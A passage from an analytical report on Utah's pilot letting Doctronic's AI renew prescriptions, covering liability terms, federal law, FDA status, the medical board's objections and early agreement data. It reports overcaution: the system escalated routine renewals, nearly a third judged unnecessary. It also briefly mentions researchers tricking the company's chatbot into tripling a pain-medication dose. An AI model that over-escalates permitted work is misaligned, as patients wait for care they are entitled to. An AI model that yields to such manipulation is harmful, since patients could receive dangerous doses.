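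Doctronic made most of the changes. Its current *Terms of Service* no longer include the malpractice disclaimer. The company now accepts that a renewal creates a physician–patient relationship, and it applies its general AI disclaimers only to the free chatbot. The $200 cap no longer covers Utah renewals.

However, Doctronic has replaced the $200 cap with another. Its total liability for renewal claims may not exceed the limits of the relevant insurance policies, and the terms do not state those limits. They should be far higher than $200, but OAIP had asked Doctronic to lift the cap, not replace it. The new clause limits "aggregate liability", which could mean that several injured patients would have to share one sum. The terms also still exclude punitive and consequential damages as far as the law allows.

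The new relationship is with a physician in an affiliated medical practice, not with Doctronic. Under the terms, each renewal is "the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not the physician looked at it. This classification helps a patient who wants to sue the doctor but does not settle Mello's question about the company. It is also in tension with Schedule A, in which DOPL agrees not to discipline the same physician for renewals issued in her name.

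Most patients would not get to court anyway, because the terms send disputes to private arbitration, one patient at a time, without a jury or a class action. Small claims and requests for an injunction are exempt. A patient can opt out only by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. In its memorandum, OAIP did not object to the arbitration clause.

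OAIP now says its contracts prohibit participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The main text of Doctronic's 2025 contract has no such clause, but it requires the company to follow any further safeguards the office prescribes, so officials could insist on the revisions.

### Who may prescribe under federal law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a state agency can waive only the state's own rules. Utah officials therefore waived only state requirements, and OAIP says its agreements are limited to state professional practice laws and rules. The summary above Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) does not make this distinction. It says that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, "[b]ut Utah officials waived those requirements".

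The main federal rule is in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Congress left the licensing to the states, so if Utah licensed pharmacists to prescribe a drug, their prescriptions would satisfy the federal rule. But Utah has not licensed Doctronic's system. DOPL has only agreed not to punish the company for operating without a license, which does not make the system a licensed practitioner.

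Utah and Doctronic avoid the problem by treating a human as the prescriber. OAIP says in its FAQ that a licensed practitioner still issues each order, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. Physicians already do something similar when they sign standing orders that let nurses give flu shots to any patient who meets certain criteria. On this view, the AI applies a physician's standing instructions, so the prescription is the physician's.

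This is harder to maintain given the wording of Schedule A, under which the company authorizes the renewal "using its artificial intelligence technology". The software also lacks the license and training that a nurse following a standing order has. The disagreement hardly matters in Phase One but would in Phase Two, when the system could send renewals that no physician had seen.

Other states may not recognize a prescription renewed by AI. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether a pharmacy in another state could lawfully fill an AI renewal or accept a transfer from Utah. The pilot mostly avoids this problem by requiring both the patient and the pharmacy to be in Utah, but a patient who moves to Idaho might try to take her prescription with her.

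Quarles also sees a conflict with a December 2025 executive order, in which the White House told federal agencies to identify state laws that obstruct a uniform national policy on AI. This objection seems weaker, because the order targets state rules that get in the way of AI, and Utah has removed some of those rules.

### Is the software a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under federal law, these include products intended to diagnose or treat disease, and software can qualify. A company may need the FDA's permission before it sells a device, depending on the device's risk.

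Doctronic maintains that its system takes part in the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The company would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that Utah took the same view and that Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the FDA.

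Penn LDI concluded that this use of software meets the definition of a device under the FDA's guidance. The chatbot "should probably be considered a device", according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press also thought that Doctronic had moved into an area the FDA regulates.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A state decides who may practice medicine, while the FDA decides which medical products companies may sell. An X-ray machine is still a medical device when a licensed doctor operates it. So even if Utah has full authority over prescribing, the FDA may still have authority over Doctronic's software.

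Doctronic has a better argument under a 2016 law that exempts some software from the device rules. The exemption covers certain programs that give recommendations to a health care professional who can independently review the basis for them. In Phase One, the company could argue that its system only advises the physician, who makes the decision. Even then, the argument is far from certain to succeed, because the system also questions the patient directly. It would be very hard to make in Phase Two, when the physician sees the recommendation only after the system has acted on it.

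The FDA has given no sign that it will intervene. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FDA told the Associated Press it had not authorized any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation. The news agency took this to mean that the FDA did not plan to act. But the FDA has not ruled that the software is exempt, and its remarks are a much weaker assurance than DOPL's written promise. It could change its approach under a new commissioner or after a serious injury.

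Until then, nobody else can easily enforce the device rules, because federal law reserves that power almost entirely for the government and courts rarely order the FDA to use it. A commentator quoted by Law360 warned that companies could escape "meaningful compliance with federal law" if the FDA ignores the issue. The journal article made the same point about Doctronic, saying that "nothing will happen" if the FDA does not act.

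### What the Healthy Technology Act would change

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), addresses both federal questions. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if a state statute authorizes the system to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the technology.

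Penn LDI argues that the bill's existence suggests the law is at least unsettled, since Congress would not need to permit something already legal. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawmakers often introduce bills to clarify the law as well as to change it, and courts give little weight to bills that have not passed. Utah and Doctronic can also reply that they do not need the bill because their prescriber is a physician.

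H.R. 238 might not help Doctronic much if it passed. The company has not announced any FDA authorization. Utah's permission comes from a temporary agreement. A statute allows such agreements, but no Utah statute authorizes an AI system to prescribe lisinopril or any other drug. Doctronic could still rely on the physician's name, but its critics could then point out that it had not followed the federal law on how an AI system may prescribe.

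The bill was still in committee when Penn LDI wrote about it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

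## Why did the medical board ask for a halt, and why did the state refuse?

In its April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot on medical grounds and to how the state had set it up. It asked for a suspension, not a permanent ban. The board wrote that it supported the Legislature's wish to explore AI and looked forward to working with OAIP on safe ways to use it in medicine.

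Mark Steinagel of DOPL and Zach Boyd of OAIP refused the next evening, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is true of Phase One, but most of the board's objections apply to what the agreement allows afterwards.

### The March meeting

The two sides had already argued in person at the board's meeting on 19 March. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes, March 19, 2026* (2026) list Boyd as a guest. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that members voiced their frustration. Several objected that Doctronic was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient, and called this essentially practicing medicine without a license. Doctronic had described renewals as a "lower risk patient encounter" and said it had left out the riskier drugs, but some members were still unhappy about particular drugs on the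 formulary.

Members also worried about who would be liable if a renewal went wrong. Boyd told the board that individual physicians could not opt their patients out of the pilot. He called it a "direct-to-consumer offering", so the choice was the patient's. This matters because a doctor can use the end of a prescription to bring a patient back. She might give a patient on lisinopril only enough refills to last until his next kidney test. If he can renew online, Doctronic's system should ask him about the test, but his doctor can no longer insist on it.

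Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the meeting he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". The letter he signed a month later is milder. The members based it on their clinical experience and cited no injured patient, mistaken renewal or study. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents either (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*). A licensing board can object before anyone is injured, though, and the pilot was only three months old.

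The board members could have cited a finding that security researchers announced a little over a month before the letter. The researchers said they had tricked the system behind the renewal service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). However, they had tested Doctronic's public chatbot, and the Utah service has some safeguards of its own.

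### Four claims and four answers

The board made four claims in its letter. The Utah Department of Commerce answered each in its reply, though not always directly.

| The board's claim | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| The board learned of the pilot only after the system was live | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state adopted many of their suggestions |
| Every renewal requires reassessment and a clinical decision | The system's assessment mirrors a clinician's, and in Phase One a physician approves each renewal |
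| Patients may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years | The system checks whether the drug still works, and patients must see a physician at regular intervals |
| "AI or other financial motivations" overrode the duty to protect patients | The state has no interest in any company's financial results |

### Consultation before the launch

Nobody disputes the first claim. Smith said in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that he and his colleagues learned of the program from news reports of its launch in January. The state could have told them earlier. In 2026 the board regularly met on the third Thursday of every other month, starting in January. If it kept the same schedule in 2025, it met in November, after Steinagel's division signed the agreement and before the state announced it.

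Steinagel and Boyd did not say that they had consulted the board, but they wrote that several medical professionals had "rigorously reviewed" the pilot. If their account is right, it addresses part of the letter, because the board members had also insisted that "professionals with medical backgrounds" review every proposal before the state puts it into practice.

But the officials did not name the reviewers or say whether the reviewers thought the pilot should go ahead. KUER asked the department about the reviewers' overall conclusions and got no immediate answer. The officials wrote that "many" of the suggested changes went into the pilot, which implies that some did not. They gave no examples of either. Only the review of the drug list is better documented.

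The department was blunter with reporters, telling the television station KUTV that the board's involvement was not required, according to Deseret News (2026), and telling KUER that state law did not require consultation. That is probably correct, since the board is not a party to these agreements. However, the board had argued that leaving it out was dangerous, not that it was illegal. The lack of consultation also meant that Boyd had to defend the drug list in March to physicians who could have criticized it before any patient used the system.

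OAIP has since been more open about its advisers. In its slides for the board, the State of Utah named twelve members of a healthcare AI advisory group, including five physicians, a physician assistant and a pharmacist. None of them sits on the medical board, and the state did not say in the slides whether any of them reviewed Doctronic's plan.

### Questioning and reassessment

The board wrote that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal "to safely adjust doses", to look for side effects and new drug interactions, and to make sure the medicine still works. The officials replied that the system's assessment mirrors a clinician's, and its questions do cover nearly the same topics.

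The exception is adjusting the dose, because the system may not change a treatment plan. The officials listed this limit among the safeguards, but the board considers a possible change of treatment one of the main reasons to reassess a patient. The limit protects patients from a bad change, but those who need a change will get it only if the system detects the need and escalates the case.

Whether it does so depends heavily on what patients tell it. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes, May 21, 2026* (2026), Smith said that an AI system's interpretation can only be as good as its information, and that patients leave things out of their medical history, intentionally or not. Patients do this with doctors too, but a doctor who knows the patient or has the chart can fill some of the gaps.

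"Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," Smith told the Associated Press in July. He gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the formulary and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. He said he often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months.

In the same story, Boyd said the system had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't address Smith's example, because a system can send doctors too many simple lisinopril renewals and still miss an ulcer that a patient on apixaban fails to mention. The blood thinners also stayed on the list when the state removed other drugs over safety concerns.

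The board overstated its case when it wrote that renewals "require physician authorization". Physicians are not Utah's only prescribers, and three of the letter's signers are physician assistants. Elsewhere in the letter, the members referred more accurately to "properly licensed medical practitioners". The correction does not help Doctronic much, because its software is not a licensed practitioner of any kind.

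### Outdated treatment

Physician review in Phase One is a weaker answer to the third claim. The woman on 10 mg of lisinopril might feel well but still have high blood pressure, and have no cuff at home to measure it. The physician reviewing her renewal would see the right drug, the dose her doctor chose and no side effects. Without a blood pressure reading, he would have no reason to think she needs 20 mg, and could reasonably approve the renewal. After four 90-day renewals, each approved by a physician, she would have spent about a year on too low a dose.

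The same thing could happen at a busy practice that renews prescriptions without seeing the patient. To address this, the state requires regular visits to a physician, in person or by telehealth. An in-person visit would probably reveal the high blood pressure, and a video visit might too if the doctor asked for a reading. But without a fixed interval between visits, the board cannot tell whether a patient could stay on the wrong dose for three months or two years.

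Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk" in a blog post quoted by Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They said 125,000 people die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and argued that AI needs to be safer than the present system, not perfect.

The comparison is fair for a patient who has run out of lisinopril and cannot get an appointment for weeks, because the old dose is very likely better for her than none. It is less fair for a patient who would otherwise have seen her doctor and had the dose corrected. The pilot's effect on health therefore depends on how many users are in each group. The figure of 125,000 deaths does not help settle this because it is not limited to lapsed prescriptions.

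### Financial motives

In its fourth and most serious claim, the board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its obligation to patients. The board offered no evidence for this and did not say whose motives it meant.

Steinagel and Boyd denied this on behalf of the state, writing that Utah and its Department of Commerce "do not promote any private company" and wanted only to find the best policy. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the department's January news release, which announced a "groundbreaking partnership" with Doctronic. Such publicity suggests that officials' reputations depended partly on the pilot's success, but it is not evidence of a financial motive.

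The officials did not discuss the company's motives, but Doctronic has a financial interest in the pilot. In January its founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If it proved safe, they hoped to expand to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. The company also has a financial reason to leave Phase One, during which every renewal takes a doctor's time.

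This means that the state should not rely only on Doctronic's own account of how well the system works, though it doesn't show that money overrode safety. OAIP seems to have accepted the need for other evidence, because its slides for the board list third-party validation of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot.

### Why the state would not pause the pilot

The officials argued that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because physicians reviewed every decision. They added that Doctronic had to report to OAIP monthly, and that OAIP could change or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks.

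This is a good argument against an immediate halt. A suspension in April would have stopped renewals that physicians were approving one at a time, so it would probably have prevented few injuries. Phase Two was not imminent either, because the pilot had not yet reached 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug classes, according to a Telehealth.org report cited by Deseret News. Reviewing physicians can catch many errors, but the officials went too far in treating physician review as proof that the program was safe, since only the results can show how many errors get through.

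Steinagel and Boyd understood the board's letter as a warning that the system "will independently authorize" renewals without enough clinical oversight. They replied mainly by describing Phase One, in which the system cannot authorize renewals independently. That is a poor answer to the board's concern about the future. They also wrote that the system would have to prove safe before each later phase began, and described the lighter review that would follow.

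They called Phase Three semi-autonomous, which is accurate for the program as a whole but not for a renewal outside the sample. Doctronic's founders were more direct about their goal, writing in their blog post, "We'll earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should." The company's response to the board promised "continued physician involvement throughout", and a monthly sample would satisfy that promise.

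The department also told KUER that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions" about how the pilot operated. That claim has some basis, because the members did not mention physician review in Phase One and warned about patients who renew "without assessment", although the system questions every patient. But according to the state's own reply, Boyd had explained these safeguards to the board in March. The members most likely knew about the physician review and left it out because it was temporary.

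As a compromise, the state could have continued Phase One and promised not to begin Phase Two until the board had examined the results. Neither side proposed this. State officials instead invited board members to look at data on concordance and escalation, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists to review them. These offers gave the board some input, but no say in when physicians would stop approving renewals in advance.

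### The complaint about open meetings

In a footnote to their reply, Steinagel and Boyd criticized how the board had produced its letter. Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act requires public bodies such as the board to deliberate and act openly. The officials wrote that such letters and recommendations "may only come out of public meetings", and that doing business outside those meetings sidesteps the purpose of the law.

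The officials had a point. The letter bears the board's name and presents its "strong recommendation", but it is dated between the board's regular March and May meetings. If members agreed on it privately, the public had no chance to hear their reasons or any dissent. But the complaint did not concern whether the pilot was safe, and the officials still answered the letter's substance.

The board dealt with the problem at its next regular meeting, on 21 May. After a state staff member explained the law and its exception for emergencies, James Sutton, a physician assistant, asked whether the board could introduce the letter and vote on it that day. William Hamilton, a physician, moved to ratify it and enter it into the record. The unanimous public vote made the letter an official position of the board.

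Three board members had not signed. Two of them, Rachel MacKay and Grant Madsen, represent the public rather than the medical professions. Both explained their decisions to the board during the discussion, but the minutes do not record their reasons. The third, Spencer Pierson, is a physician, so eleven of the board's twelve clinicians had signed.

Hamilton said he appreciated AI's integration into medicine but was concerned about how the state had gone about it. Nicole Clark, who teaches medical residents, said AI could help but its use needed balance. Two other physicians, Craig Davis and Jonathan Olsen, wanted OAIP to communicate with the board when it reviewed and tested new pilots. Boyd told members about changes his office had made since they first raised their concerns. The board voted unanimously to hold a separate meeting with OAIP on how to regulate AI safely.

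That meeting, on 18 June, led toward the working group that the board later set up. Sutton reminded his colleagues there of their duty to protect the public. He said the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes, June 18, 2026* (2026).

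## What power does the medical board have over the pilot?

The Medical Licensing Board can advise the state about Doctronic's pilot, but it cannot stop the pilot, change it or delay its next phase. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press in July that the state had "essentially told" him and his colleagues that they had no say.

Smith was paraphrasing, and no official is on record using those words. But the Utah Department of Commerce told KUER in April that state law did not require it to consult the board, and neither the law nor the contract gives the board a formal decision to make. Smith's account covers the board's influence less completely, and that influence has grown since April.

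### What "advisory" means

Utah's licensing boards mostly make recommendations. Under section 58-1-202 of the Utah Code, a board recommends rules and policies to the director of the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), screens applicants, and recommends whether to license them. If the director asks, it can preside over a disciplinary hearing and recommend an order. Under section 58-1-106, DOPL can investigate, act against a license, and pursue people who practice without one.

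The Utah Department of Commerce was therefore right to tell the board in April that it serves "in an advisory capacity". The board may recommend a policy on AI prescribing to DOPL's director, Mark Steinagel, but he does not have to follow it.

Boards decide one thing for themselves, the passing score on licensing examinations. This matters little for physicians, who take national tests. The state gave the board no comparable task for Doctronic's system, and the contract includes no passing score.

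In its ordinary work, the board can influence licensing decisions through its advice, but only DOPL can suspend a license. On 21 May, the day the board ratified its letter, DOPL staff told members about a physician on probation who had failed to file reports and had failed an audit of his continuing education. The members voted unanimously to find him non-compliant and "support the suspension" of his license, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). DOPL's own staff had brought that case to the board, whereas with Doctronic the board was asking the state to suspend a contract that DOPL had signed.

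### Who decides what

The contract and the current rules of the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) divide the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | The board's formal part |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new medical pilot | OAIP and the head of DOPL, who both sign with the company | Comments through a working group |
| Change Doctronic's proposal, including its phases | OAIP's director, in writing, after consulting DOPL | None |
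| Require extra safeguards | OAIP | None |
| Move to Phase Two | OAIP | None |
| End the agreement early | OAIP or Doctronic | None |
| Extend the agreement | OAIP, if Doctronic asks | None |

The contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets the office's director, Zach Boyd, amend the proposal in writing, including its three phases. He could keep physicians checking every renewal in advance for as long as the pilot lasts, or he could make their review lighter. Either way, he would have to consult DOPL, but he would not need a public vote or the board's opinion.

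The Associated Press wrote that a five-member board of AI specialists oversees the program. It may have meant OAIP's staff, because the contract's terms on reporting and termination give those tasks to OAIP and do not mention a separate board.

The Medical Licensing Board's best indirect way to block a new medical pilot is to try to persuade Steinagel to withhold DOPL's signature, without which the pilot can't start. In Doctronic's case, he signed before the board knew about the pilot.

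### How the waiver affects the board's usual work

If an unlicensed person were renewing prescriptions, DOPL could investigate and the board could advise it on the medical questions. But DOPL has agreed not to act against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreement, so the board has no case to advise on.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story. A real license would have given the board more power, because members could have screened the application and later recommended discipline. Doctronic's system operates under a waiver instead, so there was no application to screen and there is no license to suspend.

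The waiver also affects cases against doctors. Suppose again that a patient on apixaban reports black stools and gets a renewal anyway. If her own doctor ignored her report, she could complain to DOPL, and the board might recommend a reprimand. Now suppose Doctronic's system made the same mistake in Phase Three, under the name of a physician who never saw the case. The waiver protects that physician from discipline, so the board would probably never consider the physician's conduct.

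Some cases could still reach the board. A Doctronic physician might carelessly approve a dangerous renewal in Phase One, or mishandle a patient the system had escalated. The waiver does not clearly protect the physician in either case.

The board may also hear little about problems with the software. Doctronic must tell patients that they can complain to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), and it must report complaints and any harm it learns of to the same office. OAIP's FAQ directs complaints about a licensed practitioner to DOPL and general concerns about a pilot to OAIP. A patient who thinks a chatbot made the mistake would naturally write to OAIP. The contract does not require OAIP to pass her complaint on to the board, but does not prohibit it either.

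### The working group

The board began to take on a regular role at its special meeting on AI on 18 June. The agenda from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) included "How to best advise OAIP" and which experts the office should consult, but not whether to repeat the call for a suspension.

Jonathan Olsen, an osteopathic physician on the board, suggested that the board propose a working group. Smith asked Boyd and the department whether it had the authority to do so. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), Steinagel explained the board's options and a DOPL administrator asked for the names of volunteers, but the members took no vote. The board probably had that authority, because section 58-1-203 of the Utah Code lets DOPL set up advisory peer committees with a board's help.

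The board members had little outside guidance to follow. Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards told them that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician, and that the federation had not written guidance for AI acting autonomously.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for 16 July listed the group as a discussion item. The September agenda scheduled an update on the group's work.

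*AI in Clinical Medicine*, a State of Utah slide presentation, suggested that the proposed group might review each AI system's proposed use, along with evidence about the system's competence and supervision, and then "[p]rovide recommendations to Medical Board". The group would therefore be advising the board, which itself has only an advisory role. The presentation also listed the lack of a defined "pathway for Board review" as a gap in regulation.

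In practice the group deals with OAIP directly. In its FAQ, the office now describes four steps for reviewing a proposed medical pilot:

1. OAIP examines what the AI system would do, how risky it is, and which rules the company wants the state to relax.
2. Independent clinicians and the office's own network of advisers assess the medical evidence and the safeguards.
3. OAIP presents the proposal to the board's working group, and to other licensing boards where relevant, for their comments.
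4. The company revises its proposal in response to the comments, usually more than once.

If the third step had existed in 2025, board members would have seen Doctronic's plan and drug list before launch, which would have addressed one of their main complaints. The fourth step gives their comments some force because OAIP requires companies to make revisions.

The working group still only advises, and OAIP and DOPL decide whether the revisions are good enough to sign. OAIP describes no way for the group to block a proposal and does not promise to explain why it has rejected the group's advice. The four steps also apply only to new proposals, not to moving Doctronic to Phase Two, which is the decision that worried the board most.

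OAIP calls the licensing boards' role "substantial" and says the medical board is "well placed to tell us where a pilot's oversight is thin". OAIP also notes that the law directs it to consult "the relevant agencies" on an agreement's terms. For Doctronic the relevant agency is DOPL, so OAIP could apparently meet that duty without speaking to the board. The working group seems to depend on the officials' willingness to use it, and a later director could stop using it.

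The group also has a lot to read, including the roughly 40 new proposals mentioned in the State of Utah's slides for the board. The full board usually meets every two months and has other work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for September listed five appointments with individual doctors, as well as investigations, education audits and the AI update. A smaller group can meet more often, but OAIP does not name the group's members in the FAQ or say whether the public may attend. That is awkward because the officials criticized the board in April for acting outside public meetings.

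### Access to the data

Officials invited the board in April to review data on concordance and escalation, but neither that invitation nor the contract's section on reporting gives the board a right to the data. Doctronic must send OAIP a monthly report that includes how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. It must also send OAIP the benchmark results for each phase.

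The board has received at least a summary of the early data. The slides cover it in four short points, without a concordance rate or the number of escalations. OAIP may have shown members more in person or given the working group fuller reports, but there is no public record of that.

If OAIP declined to share the monthly reports, the board could request them under Utah's public records law, as anyone else could. The board would be better off with a standing right to the reports, because it could then check the evidence before OAIP decided on Phase Two.

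### Has the board changed the pilot?

The board has probably had some influence. Boyd changed the pilot after members raised their concerns, and the improvements listed in the slides include a clearer process for certain drugs and the removal of one drug. OAIP has now removed two drugs.

Board members had objected to particular drugs in March, but it is unclear whether their objections led to the removals. KUER did not report which drugs they named, and the officials were also hearing from other people, including the security researchers who had tested Doctronic's chatbot.

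The board has had no visible effect on whether the state goes ahead. In October, less than six months after the board's letter, Utah approved three more medical pilots. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), all three could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review. But Boyd said that board members had helped develop the acne pilot, so they were involved earlier than they had been with Doctronic.

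### The decision to extend

Doctronic's first term ended around 24 October 2026, and OAIP had to decide whether to continue the pilot. There is no public sign that the office has extended it or let it lapse. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still covered Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, but that was about two weeks before the term ended.

The board had no formal part in the decision and, because of its meeting schedule, little chance to comment. Doctronic had to request an extension by about 24 September. The board held its regular meeting on 17 September, and the agenda included an update from the AI working group but no item on extending Doctronic's contract. Its next regular meeting was on 19 November, almost four weeks after the term ended.

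After Doctronic made a last-minute request, the members could not have responded publicly as a board without another special meeting like the one in June, but OAIP did not have to wait for one.

DOPL's role in extending the pilot is less clear. OAIP says the head of the regulating agency must sign every agreement, but it describes continuing Doctronic's pilot as a decision for "this office". If an extension also needs DOPL's signature, Steinagel could refuse to sign, and the board would be advising someone with the power to end the pilot. Otherwise, DOPL has even less control over the pilot than it had at the start.

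OAIP says in its FAQ that it may grant up to two extensions, but Doctronic's contract still allows only one. A second would run to October 2028 and would presumably require the parties to amend the contract.

If the agreement has lapsed, so has DOPL's promise not to enforce the licensing rules, and the system is no longer allowed to authorize renewals under the agreement. Doctronic would also have owed OAIP a final report on any injuries, lawsuits and complaints within 30 days, by about 23 November. An extension would probably postpone that report. The board has good reason to ask for the same information now, because it would help the board judge whether the pilot should continue.

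### What the Legislature could change

Only the Legislature can give the board a firm right to decide. OAIP must send the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee a public report before 30 November each year, covering its findings, its current agreements and any laws it recommends. This year's report should be the first to include results from AI renewals, since Doctronic had not launched when the 2025 report was due. It is unclear whether OAIP has published it yet, or whether it will recommend a role for the board.

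Lawmakers expect to write new rules for AI, according to *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026). The law behind the pilots expires on 1 July 2027 unless they renew it. A renewal could require the board's consent before any pilot stops having physicians review prescriptions in advance. That would give physicians a veto over a possible competitor, which supporters of the pilots would surely resist. A weaker version could require OAIP to publish the board's advice and answer it in writing, which would leave the decision with OAIP but make the board harder to ignore.

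OAIP has asked the board to help assess four longer-term models for regulating medical AI, and some would give the board more to do than others.

- *Physician licensure.* The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and DOPL would then enforce the rules. This is closest to what the board already does for people, so members could plausibly screen systems and recommend discipline.
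- *Collaborative practice.* The AI system would work under a physician's oversight. The board could hold the physician to account but would have no direct authority over the software.
- *Clinical trials.* The state would rely on evidence from structured, monitored trials. Researchers would do most of the work, and the board might advise on what to measure.
- *Lifecycle management.* The state would keep checking a system for bias, bad outcomes and declining performance for as long as it was in use. The board has no obvious place in this model unless the Legislature gives it one.

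At least one legislator, Utah House minority whip Jennifer Dailey-Provost, already sits on OAIP's healthcare AI advisory group.

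## What do the pilot's first results show?

In May 2026 the state published figures for what it called the first five months of the pilot, whose launch it had announced on 6 January. Doctronic's system recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each of these recommendations agreed 91% of the time. The system seems to decide much as a doctor would from the same information. But the figures do not cover what happened to patients afterwards, and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own.

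### The five-month data

All the cases come from Phase One. Based on Fierce Healthcare's reporting, "agreement" in these figures means only that when the system recommended a renewal, the physician judged it appropriate given the information the system had gathered.

In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the request for more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

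The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, for example because a patient needed new laboratory work or had complications. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious.

The percentages refer to different totals, so they are easier to follow for 100 requests.

| What the system did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
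| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalated | The escalation was justified | 19 |
| Escalated | The escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician and the system agreed on about 85 of the 100 requests. In most of the rest, the system was more cautious than the physician.

Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The smaller the sample, the more the observed 91% could differ by chance from the system's long-run rate. With 100 requests, the long-run rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 82% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, the range would narrow to between 89% and 93%.

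The state should have the number from Doctronic's monthly reports. The medical board also has a claim to at least some of this information, because Doctronic promised in its proposal that benchmark results "will be shared with the state medical board". The proposal, which is in the contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, does not specify when or in how much detail.

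The two reports also give no breakdown by drug. The rate for a small group such as the anticoagulants could be much lower than the 91% across all requests.

### Why the 97% figure is generous

The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could increase the number of agreements but not reduce it.

If a second physician had also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first approved at once, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, six more renewals would have been in dispute. Both physicians would then have approved only about 60 of the 72 recommendations, or 83%, at once. The real figure would probably be higher, because a straightforward case that satisfies one doctor will usually satisfy another. But it could not exceed 91%, because the first physician had already questioned the rest.

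The second physician agreed with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Some of the first physicians' questions may have been unnecessary, or the second physicians may have been too lenient. It is hard to tell which without knowing what happened to the patients.

The State of Utah told the medical board in its slides that reviewers agreed with the system "as often as they agree with each other". This would be a good result, because doctors often differ over borderline cases and nobody can expect a system to agree with all of them. But the slides include no rate for either comparison. To measure how often physicians agree with each other, the state would need two of them to review the same ordinary cases independently. The published second reviews cover only disputed cases, which are a poor sample for this purpose.

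### The reviewers and the patients

Doctronic has a financial interest in high agreement, and its own physicians decided whether to agree. But they did not simply accept whatever the system did. They questioned 9% of its recommendations and found nearly a third of its escalations unnecessary. They also had a reason to be careful, because DOPL could probably still discipline them for approving a bad renewal.

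These physicians were also approving or refusing decisions the system had already made, and someone who sees a plausible recommendation first may look less hard for reasons to reject it. Doctronic's researchers acknowledged a similar problem in an earlier study of the company's AI, in which clinicians received the AI's notes before seeing the patient.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient on lisinopril forgets to mention that she now takes ibuprofen every day, the physician and the system both work from the same incomplete history, and the state counts their matching decisions as agreement. A high agreement rate is good evidence that the system makes sensible decisions from the information it has, but weak evidence that the information is complete.

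The patients chose to use the service, which could bias the results in either direction. Many may have stable conditions and want to avoid a routine appointment, and their renewals would be easy to get right. Others may have turned to Doctronic because they no longer have a doctor, so nobody may have checked their treatment for some time. The published percentages do not separate these groups, so it is unclear how well the results would apply to a larger and more varied population.

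### The trade-off in reducing escalations

OAIP wrote of the unnecessary escalations in the data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" for a new system like this one, TechTarget reported. The office added that less caution could eventually improve access to care, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

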